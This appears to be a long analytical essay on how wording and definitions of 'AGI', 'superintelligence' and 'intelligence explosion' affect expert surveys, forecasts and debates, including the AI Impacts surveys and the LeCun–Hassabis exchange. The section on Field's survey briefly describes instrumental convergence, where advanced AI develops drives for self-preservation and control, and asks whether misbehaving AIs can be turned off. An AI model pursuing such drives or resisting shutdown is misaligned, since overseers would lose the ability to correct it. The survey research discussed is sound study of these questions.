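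Some of the disagreement was about substance, not just words. In slides from about five years later, Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had considered the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. He reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view. Progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically, he said, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. That progress would not have given anyone a reason to reconsider if the sides had differed only over the meaning of a phrase. But Selman was describing a general change of mood, and a researcher could become more concerned about progress without accepting that an intelligence explosion was likely.

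### Hutter's reply to Chalmers

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted a special issue to the singularity, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) was one of the replies to Chalmers. Hutter wanted to add to Chalmers's analysis, and above all to ask what an intelligence explosion could mean. Chalmers had distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster and faster, though he thought the two could reinforce each other. Hutter also separated them, and compared what the superintelligent participants would experience with what ordinary humans would see from outside.

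To see why the point of view matters, suppose that some uploaded people live in a simulated world, and an engineer makes the whole simulation run a thousand times faster. From outside, they seem to do a year's research in less than nine hours. But they notice nothing, because their clocks, experiments and colleagues have all sped up by the same factor. They are no better at chess than before and find the same problems difficult, so they have become faster without becoming more intelligent.

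The measure of universal intelligence that Hutter devised with Legg treats speed in a similar way. The agent and its environment take turns, so the environment waits however long the agent takes to choose. The same program therefore gets the same score on two computers, even if one is a thousand times faster. Speed does matter in the real world, where a self-driving car that takes ten minutes to notice a pedestrian is useless even if it always reaches the right conclusion.

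Hutter also considered whether intelligence has an upper limit. The universal measure has a highest possible score, so intelligence on that scale can't increase without limit. This alone doesn't refute Chalmers, because his AI++ only has to be far more intelligent than people. Whether an increase looks like an explosion can also depend on the scale. If successive machines solve 90%, 99% and 99.9% of the problems on a test, their scores appear to be levelling off, but each machine makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the one before.

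Separating speed from intelligence shows that some objections to an intelligence explosion apply to only one version of the argument. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises several by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. One is that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thought. Walsh used this example to argue that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, whereas Vinge, who had already used a speeded-up dog to show that speed has limits, still expected superhuman intelligence. Walsh's objection is effective against someone who assumes that enough speed will produce any ability, but less effective against Good, whose first machine is already a better designer than any person.

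The remaining disagreement is about how much thinking faster would help machines become more intelligent. Suppose a team needs six months of thinking and six months of experiments to design a better machine. If the team thinks a thousand times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project takes six months and about four hours. If the experiments also run on computers and speed up by the same factor, it takes less than nine hours. So the answer depends heavily on how much of AI research consists of waiting for things that can't go faster. Distinguishing the two kinds of intelligence explosion helps us see that we need to find this out, but we can't learn it from a definition.

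### Etzioni's poll about superintelligence

In the fourth exchange, both sides worked from the same definition. In March 2016, the AAAI polled 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field, on behalf of Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the poll had only one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we will achieve" it. The question attributed this definition to Bostrom's book, though it is closer to the wording of his 1998 paper. Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%:

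| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni reported the results that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline that said experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. By their account, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him count 92.5% of the Fellows as unworried. But Russell was one of the Fellows who answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried.

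The two sides used "threat" differently. Etzioni, on this account, counted a danger as a threat only if it was fairly close, while Dafoe and Russell also counted a distant danger if it might be irreversible and people needed to start work on it well in advance. They compared this kind of danger with climate change, which we don't ignore just because the worst effects may be decades away. They also pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being imminent.

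Much of the argument about the poll disappears if we bar the word "threat". Everyone can accept that, of the Fellows who replied, most expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and 75% expected it eventually. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have written a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable. That would have been an exaggeration too, because none of the four answers was "probably, but I'm not sure".

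Etzioni didn't ask in his poll whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Dafoe and Russell cited a survey in which Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers a similar question. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. This is more relevant to whether experts were worried, though it concerned human-level machines, not superintelligence as Etzioni defined it. In both surveys, the people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't.

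Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that a nuclear engineer can study meltdowns without forgetting that power stations produce electricity. They also pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a single, carefully chosen case, and Good's guess that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978 was just as wrong in the other direction. But Rutherford's mistake supports their more modest point that an expert's confidence is a poor reason not to prepare.

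In his response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said everyone should use data to assess claims about AI risk. He didn't discuss whether people should start work on a danger that might be decades away, which was the main disagreement left. A more precise date for superintelligence would only partly help resolve it, because it also depends on how bad the outcome might be, how long a solution would take, and what else researchers could do with their time.

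### LeCun and Hassabis on "general intelligence"

The most recent exchange was between two leading AI researchers, neither of whom thought existing systems had reached human level. In December 2025, Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which he said we play very badly because we can't remember enough possible lines of play.

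Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that human brains and today's large AI models come close to this, and compared them to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

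LeCun and three colleagues answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They used "universal intelligence" in Legg and Hutter's sense, as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. They took Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and resources. They denied that humans have either ability, and therefore denied confusing the two.

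Hassabis's charge was partly fair. Being bad at chess counts against human generality only if a general intelligence has to be good at nearly everything, which is close to what "universal" means. If it only has to cope with a wide range of problems, as in many definitions of AGI, a few weaknesses don't matter. But Hassabis's own standard, being able to learn anything computable, is almost as demanding. Goldfeder and colleagues also quote an earlier definition of his, under which AGI should be able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", a third standard that humans meet automatically.

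The two men's claims about chess are easier to reconcile, because Hassabis was talking about what people could do in theory and LeCun about what they can do in practice. Suppose a program examines 100 million positions before each move. A person with the program's instructions and unlimited paper could do the same calculations and choose the same move, but at one position a minute, each move would take about 190 years. Even an old office computer meets the theoretical standard, since it can run any program with enough time and memory. So comparing brains to Turing machines doesn't show that brains are general in a more interesting way, because following a program is much easier than discovering one.

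Goldfeder and colleagues replied that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) different rules for sorting those sets into two groups. But nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and we would have no reason to learn them. The fraction of all possible problems we can solve is therefore a poor measure of how many useful ones we can solve.

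LeCun and his colleagues also care mostly about useful problems. Their proposed alternative to AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", has to be able to learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do, and to fill gaps in what we can do. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun has said that he hates the term "AGI" but thinks human-level intelligence in machines is possible. If we state their views without the words "general" and "universal", he and Hassabis seem to agree that people can learn an impressive range of things but are bad at many others, and that machines could eventually match us. Their dispute about whether general intelligence *exists* was therefore mostly about words.

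One real disagreement is about whether AI should specialise. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every problem. They also argue that a system with limited energy will do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. But the theorem doesn't establish how many of the problems people care about one method could handle well. The argument about energy is strongest when tasks have little in common. Learning one thing sometimes reduces the effort of learning another, as when someone who can read uses that skill to study both law and medicine. Researchers will learn more by comparing broad and specialised systems on the same tasks than by arguing about whether humans are general.

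They also disagreed about how close machines were to human level, though less than their language suggested. LeCun called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". But Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis also thought the systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men said language models were not a path to it. By May, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder, while LeCun was saying that current AI wasn't intelligent. Oriol Vinyals, a co-leader of Google's Gemini project, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he thought they lacked the ability to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs.

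Agreeing about whether humans are general intelligences wouldn't bring people much closer on the risks. Yampolskiy, like LeCun, argues that they aren't, and he borrows one of LeCun's thought experiments to do it. But according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

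### Are these debates really about history?

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, argue that people disagree about the future of AI mainly because they have different views of history and technological change. They set aside whether AI will be good or bad for us, and ask why some people expect it to transform society while others don't. They call the two camps "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and think that technical knowledge can't settle the three questions that divide them:

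- Can intelligence exist without biology, and could we recognise it?
- How far back should we look for trends, and how far ahead can we predict?
- Will innovation speed up, continue at a steady rate or slow down?

Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis disagree on the third question. Modis thinks Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for exponential growth. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it approaches a limit. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he expects a new technology to take over as each one levels off, so that overall progress keeps accelerating.

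Early data may not show who is right. In the following table, one quantity doubles at every step, and the other starts in almost the same way but can't exceed 1,000:

| Step | Exponential growth | S-curve with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

At step 5, the numbers are so close that a forecaster would have to choose between the curves for some other reason, such as a general belief about how technology develops. This supports Fisher and Severini. But by step 10 the difference is obvious, so a forecast based on such a belief can still turn out to be wrong. In an example Fisher and Severini give themselves, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

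Their account fits some of the five exchanges well. The AAAI panel saw little urgency partly because AI had progressed slowly, and Etzioni and his critics disagreed about how far ahead it makes sense to look. It fits others less well. According to Selman, many researchers changed their minds when machine perception started to work, which is a fact about the systems. LeCun's doubts about language models are also technical, since he thinks they handle the physical world in the wrong way.

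The first question on the list is also partly about what words mean. Fisher and Severini count Searle among the strongest skeptics because he denied that a computer could be intelligent just by running a program. But his argument was about whether a computer understands, not what it can do, so someone could agree with him and still expect programs to transform society by doing most of its work.

The word "AGI" causes a similar problem. Fisher and Severini deliberately define it loosely as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. A person could think that GPT-6 Astra already meets this definition and still doubt that it will transform society. Another could expect a transformation, but only from machines that can do every job. The two might give opposite answers when asked whether "AGI" will be transformative, even if they shared a view of history and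 made the same forecast for every machine.

Fisher and Severini recommend that governments consult historians, philosophers and political theorists, as well as computer scientists, about AI. This is sensible advice for deciding how much weight to give past trends, or how far in advance to prepare for a danger. But historians can't tell us whether a language model will learn to find its way around an unfamiliar kitchen, because somebody has to build a robot and test it to find out.

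## How far do expert and public answers depend on the wording?

Changing the wording of a question can move researchers' forecasts by decades, even when both versions describe almost the same event. But unclear words explain only part of the disagreement about AI. Researchers who choose the same criteria for intelligence still disagree about whether AI systems meet them, and people give very different forecasts even for specific achievements that can be described without the term "AGI".

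### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the autumn of 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their forecasts for two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, respondents had to consider feasibility, not adoption, and ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

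AI Impacts randomly assigned the questions to respondents. The 1,714 answers about machines doing every task gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but the 774 answers about machines doing every occupation gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116.

These dates are the years in which the respondents' average probability reached 50%, not the median respondent's dates. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves.

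The 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI (2047) and full automation (2116) is surprising. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, and it might come earlier, since some tasks aren't part of anyone's job. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to contradict themselves. But large groups chosen at random should have similar opinions on average, so most of the gap must come from the questions. Psychologists call a difference in answers a framing effect when it comes from a question's wording rather than its subject.

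The gap also appeared in the other surveys. AI Impacts published the latest one in September 2026, though its 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives both dates:

| Year of answers | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
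| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers now expect faster progress, and the gap between their forecasts for HLMI and full automation has shrunk in years. The ratio has stayed about the same, however, with full automation roughly four times as far away as HLMI in each survey.

### What else could explain the gap?

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. It is a pure framing effect only if the two questions are about the same event, and there are several reasons why respondents may not have understood them that way.

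Only the HLMI question told people to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". This could change a pessimist's answers a good deal. Without that assumption, someone who sees a 30% chance that a war or other disaster will permanently end AI research would not give even odds until the year in which the chance assuming no disaster reaches about 71%. That could be decades later than the year it reaches 50%. But this could explain the whole gap only if a great many researchers expected a disaster.

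The questions that came first were also different. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to say when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an existing occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Many of the researchers named jobs rather like their own. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. People who have just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs.

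Some respondents may have taken "occupations" to include physical work but "tasks" to mean mainly desk work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, points out that "every task" is a very high bar because it covers more than intellectual tasks. Anyone who read it less literally was forecasting something easier. Others may have answered the question about occupations by estimating when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to.

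The forecasts for single tasks help test these explanations. Respondents in 2023 expected a machine to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, so physical work alone probably doesn't push full automation back to 2116. They also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, which is three years longer than they expected it to take to do *every* task. The date for HLMI therefore looks too early for what the question literally asks, whether or not the date for full automation is too late.

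If people imagined different events, ambiguity explains part of the gap, and clearer questions would reduce it. If they imagined the same event but were influenced by the examples, clearer definitions wouldn't help much. The two questions in the AI Impacts survey differ in several ways at once, so comparing their answers doesn't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by changing one feature at a time, such as by asking about every task with and without the list of occupations first.

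### The same definition, asked in two ways

Another part of AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept the definition of HLMI fixed but asked about it in two ways. Half of the respondents to the HLMI question estimated the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

The first group gave a 50% chance within 17 years, by about 2040, and the second group within 34 years, by about 2057. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the well-known date of 2047.

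A more exact definition of HLMI would not remove this difference, because both groups were given the same one. Asking people about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead may suggest that these are sensible dates to consider, while asking for a year leaves them free to choose an early one. So even if everyone agreed on the meaning of "AGI", different question wordings could still produce dates 17 years apart.

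The surveys are more informative about how forecasts change, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. In 2022, the combined forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, even the version of the question that produces later dates put it only 34 years away. The wording can't explain that drop, so researchers had changed their minds.

### The chance of a catastrophe

AI Impacts also used three versions of a question about whether AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw only one version.

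| Possible cause in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version is narrower than the first, because losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. It can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet respondents gave it higher probabilities, perhaps because a specific cause is easier to imagine. The medians make the difference look larger than it is, since the mean rose by only about a fifth. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double if a few of them choose 10% instead of 5%.

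Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in a 2025 FAQ on their methodology that the main finding doesn't depend on the wording. Every version of the question had a median answer of 5% or 10%, as did a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. These results convincingly support her claim that the typical respondent saw at least a 5% chance of something like extinction.

The results are less reassuring if we ask how many researchers are seriously worried. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, "depending on how we asked". A journalist could accurately report either that a minority of researchers thought this or that a narrow majority did. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general version of the question rose from 5%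 to 10% in the December 2024 survey.

### Taking "intelligence explosion" apart

The 2009 AAAI panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion" but did not make clear which claim it doubted. AI Impacts avoided this problem in 2023 by putting three separate questions to different respondents.

One group read an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 47% thought the argument was unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it was likely. The rest gave it about an even chance.

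A second group had to assume that HLMI existed and estimate the chance of a dramatic increase in the rate of progress, for example by a factor of ten. Their median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. A third group estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions". Their medians were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty.

Together, these answers suggest that many researchers doubted a sudden explosion but expected something similar within a generation. Asking only whether they believed in an "intelligence explosion" would have missed this. The third question is still a poor measure of expectations about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because machines could count as vastly better just by being vastly cheaper, even if they did every job only as well as a person.

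### How "HLMI" acquired two meanings

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They wanted a definition based on what a machine could do, and they avoided older terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because these would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups.

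They polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI events in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 among the AGI participants, 2048 among the philosophers and theorists, and 2050 in each of the other two groups. The AGI participants gave the earliest date, but by no more than ten years. Some of the groups were small (only 29 of the most cited authors replied), so the exact differences don't mean much. Still, belonging to the AGI research community made far less difference than the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" did in the later surveys.

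AI Impacts then kept the term HLMI but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that matched the typical worker in 60% of professions would be HLMI for Müller and Bostrom but would fall far short of the AI Impacts standard.

Even specialists can confuse the two definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasting methods, rightly warns that survey wording has large effects, citing the 69-year gap. But it describes HLMI using the older definition, doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", although the dates come from people who were asked about the newer one. Anyone relying on the review would think that researchers expected machines to reach the easier standard in 2047, when this was their date for the much harder one.

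Respondents don't seem to notice how widely their forecasts vary. AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their expectations for HLMI differed from those of a typical researcher in the field. Only 10% said a lot, and 44% said not much.

### Forecasts for different kinds of AGI

Forecasts made in 2026 also depend on the definition. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, has separate questions about "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The weaker standard requires a system to pass tests on a computer, such as holding a conversation, answering a school mathematics exam and learning an old video game. The stronger one also requires it to control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the weaker standard and October 2032 for the stronger one.

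The Forecasting Research Institute set a more demanding standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
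|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a set of tests on a computer | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | One system passes harder tests, including a physical one | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
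| AI Impacts, full automation | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The two Metaculus forecasts are the easiest to compare, because they come from the same website on the same day. Their four-year difference is probably due mostly to the definitions. The other comparisons also involve different people, dates and methods. The AI Impacts survey answers were more than eighteen months old when they were published, and the survey probably included too few researchers from leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it uses to find respondents. None of the forecasts reflects GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

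The different definitions also can't explain the order of the dates. HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to beat every worker, so it is harder to achieve than the institute's AGI, yet its forecast date is eight years earlier. Either the two groups of experts expect different rates of progress or many of them weren't answering the question as written.

The institute's 2050 date is also conditional. Its experts gave a median chance of 80% that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and they gave the date assuming that this happens. A forecaster with exactly these views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their even-odds date would be later. Reporting that "experts expect AGI by 2050" without the condition would make them sound more confident than they are.

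The institute once made a similar mistake itself. In an earlier survey, it described a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI would write Pulitzer-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks. It asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario most closely matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the scenario and still be certain that those people would be wrong. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

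Experts also disagree about events that can be described without any of these terms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a likelihood of 81%, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Different definitions of "AGI" can't explain the gap, because the question didn't use the term. Such disagreements are also easier to settle. OpenAI has since announced a proposed solution to one of the problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, and if mathematicians accept it, the experts who gave the higher likelihood will have been closer.

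### Do researchers mean the same thing by "intelligence"?

If disagreement came mainly from unclear words, researchers who agreed about what intelligence requires should mostly agree about which systems have it. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues tested something close to this in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, they surveyed 303 researchers in fields including language processing, machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience. Respondents were given ten criteria, each with a short definition, and chose which were relevant to their own use of "intelligence".

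The researchers surveyed by Højer and colleagues agreed surprisingly often on the criteria for intelligence. About 86% chose generalization, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, with no significant differences between research areas or between universities and companies. Only 29% agreed that the systems of the time, such as ChatGPT, were intelligent. When they voted on which living things and machines counted as intelligent, language models ranked between ants and amoebas.

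Respondents disagreed about whether the systems met the criteria. About 54% said that the systems lacked generalization, 55% that they lacked adaptability and 59% that they lacked reasoning. About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers did not. Yet the two groups chose much the same criteria, except that fewer students thought intelligence required interacting with an environment. That exception seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in their verdicts.

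These results count against the idea that people disagree about machine intelligence only because they define it differently. But respondents may still have understood the criteria differently, as Højer and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers could both tick "reasoning" when one means solving a logic puzzle and the other means making a discovery. In that case, asking about "reasoning" instead of "intelligence" only moves the ambiguity to another word. Removing it would require a particular test, and 62% of the respondents thought that no adequate test of intelligence existed. The most popular kind, with 37%, was a test of generalization.

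Another 86 people started the survey without finishing it, and many of them stopped just before or during the questions about intelligence. They may simply have been busy, but Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested enough to volunteer had trouble saying what they meant by intelligence.

The 29% figure is out of date as a judgment of AI, because the respondents were assessing the language models of nearly two years ago. GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on ARC-AGI-3, which tests something close to the criterion they chose most often. A new survey would show whether they really judge intelligence by that criterion. Researchers who denied that the old systems could generalize and still call the new ones unintelligent would need to explain which criterion Astra fails.

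Only 16.2% of respondents said that creating intelligent technology was one of their goals, although they could choose several. Far more wanted to add to scientific knowledge (72.5%) or make something useful (58.1%). The true share among researchers may be even lower, since people interested in intelligence were probably more likely to take part. So most respondents don't see themselves as trying to build what the word "AI" seems to describe. The minority who do were also more likely to call existing systems intelligent. They may know more about what the systems can do, or they may like to think their work is succeeding, but the survey data don't show which.

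### Knowing the words and knowing the ideas

Some of the terms that writers on AI risk use to explain superintelligence are unfamiliar to many other experts. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety how well they knew eight terms. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

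Specialists in any field have words that outsiders don't know. More than 40% of the same experts knew equally little about "empirical risk minimization" and "Markov random fields", which are standard terms in machine learning. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

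The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this is wrong by Field's own results. The 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and others knew a little about it or had at least heard of it. The abstract therefore makes the term seem far more obscure than it is.

Field suggests that some experts may dismiss the risks because they are unfamiliar with the research, not because they disagree with it. Those who knew AI safety terms tended to worry more. Of the people less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% thought we could always just turn off AIs that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. But this pattern may partly reflect who knows the terms. AI safety researchers, who both know them and worry about the risks, made up about 9% of the sample, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.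 The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each participant read one of four short texts, including an essay by Stuart Russell about the dangers of AI and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This suggests that introducing experts to the arguments won't quickly produce agreement, but it doesn't refute Field's explanation, because a short text can't replace months of study.

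Field defined "AGI" for survey participants as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. This makes the answers easier to interpret. Under this definition, the 42% who agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about might still have thought that a less capable system that could do most office work was close enough to worry about. But we can't know how many of them used Field's definition rather than their own.

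### What changes when the public is asked?

Different names for the same technology can affect what the public thinks of it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, ran two experiments, with 397 and 622 people, in which they varied only the term for a decision-making system. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it. But Langer and colleagues studied names for ordinary software. No published experiment seems to have described the same very capable system to different people and varied only whether it was called "AGI", "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". We therefore don't know how much these words alone add to public hope or fear.

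The press can also introduce one of these terms after people have answered. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports a study in which experts doubted that AI would progress as fast as the industry expects. The article contrasts this with a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Such a system might be only slightly better than most people and worse than the best experts in every field, which would leave it well short of Bostrom's superintelligence. An expert could therefore agree with Amodei and still think that superintelligence was a long way off.

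Large differences remain when the questions are more concrete. For *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

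"Nobel-level" is a little vague, but probably not vague enough to produce a gap of 52 percentage points. The question about people's own work is harder to interpret because the two groups do different jobs, so a programmer at Anthropic and a nurse could give different answers and both be right. The staff know more about the newest systems, but they chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress and may profit from it, so their forecasts aren't necessarily better.

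Sacher and colleagues found that, among both the staff and the public, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups. They seem to have similar ideas about what very capable AI would mean for jobs, but they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

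## Does the vagueness do harm, or does it serve a purpose?

The vagueness of "AGI" has done some good and some harm. It let researchers, futurists and investors start work together without first agreeing on what they were building. It also makes claims about AI easier to misunderstand and harder to refute. Most people who write about these effects argue from examples, which can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

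The most detailed case for harm is in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes all six worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | People share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal |
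| Supercharging Bad Science | Poorly defined concepts lead to experiments that don't test anything definite |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | People present a political or ethical choice as a technical one |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives, not merit, decide which goals researchers adopt |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for |
| Normalized Exclusion | Many communities and disciplines have no say in the goals |

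Goal Lottery and Normalized Exclusion are mainly about money and power, and they could occur even if everyone defined AGI the same way. The other four depend at least partly on language.

### An illusion of consensus

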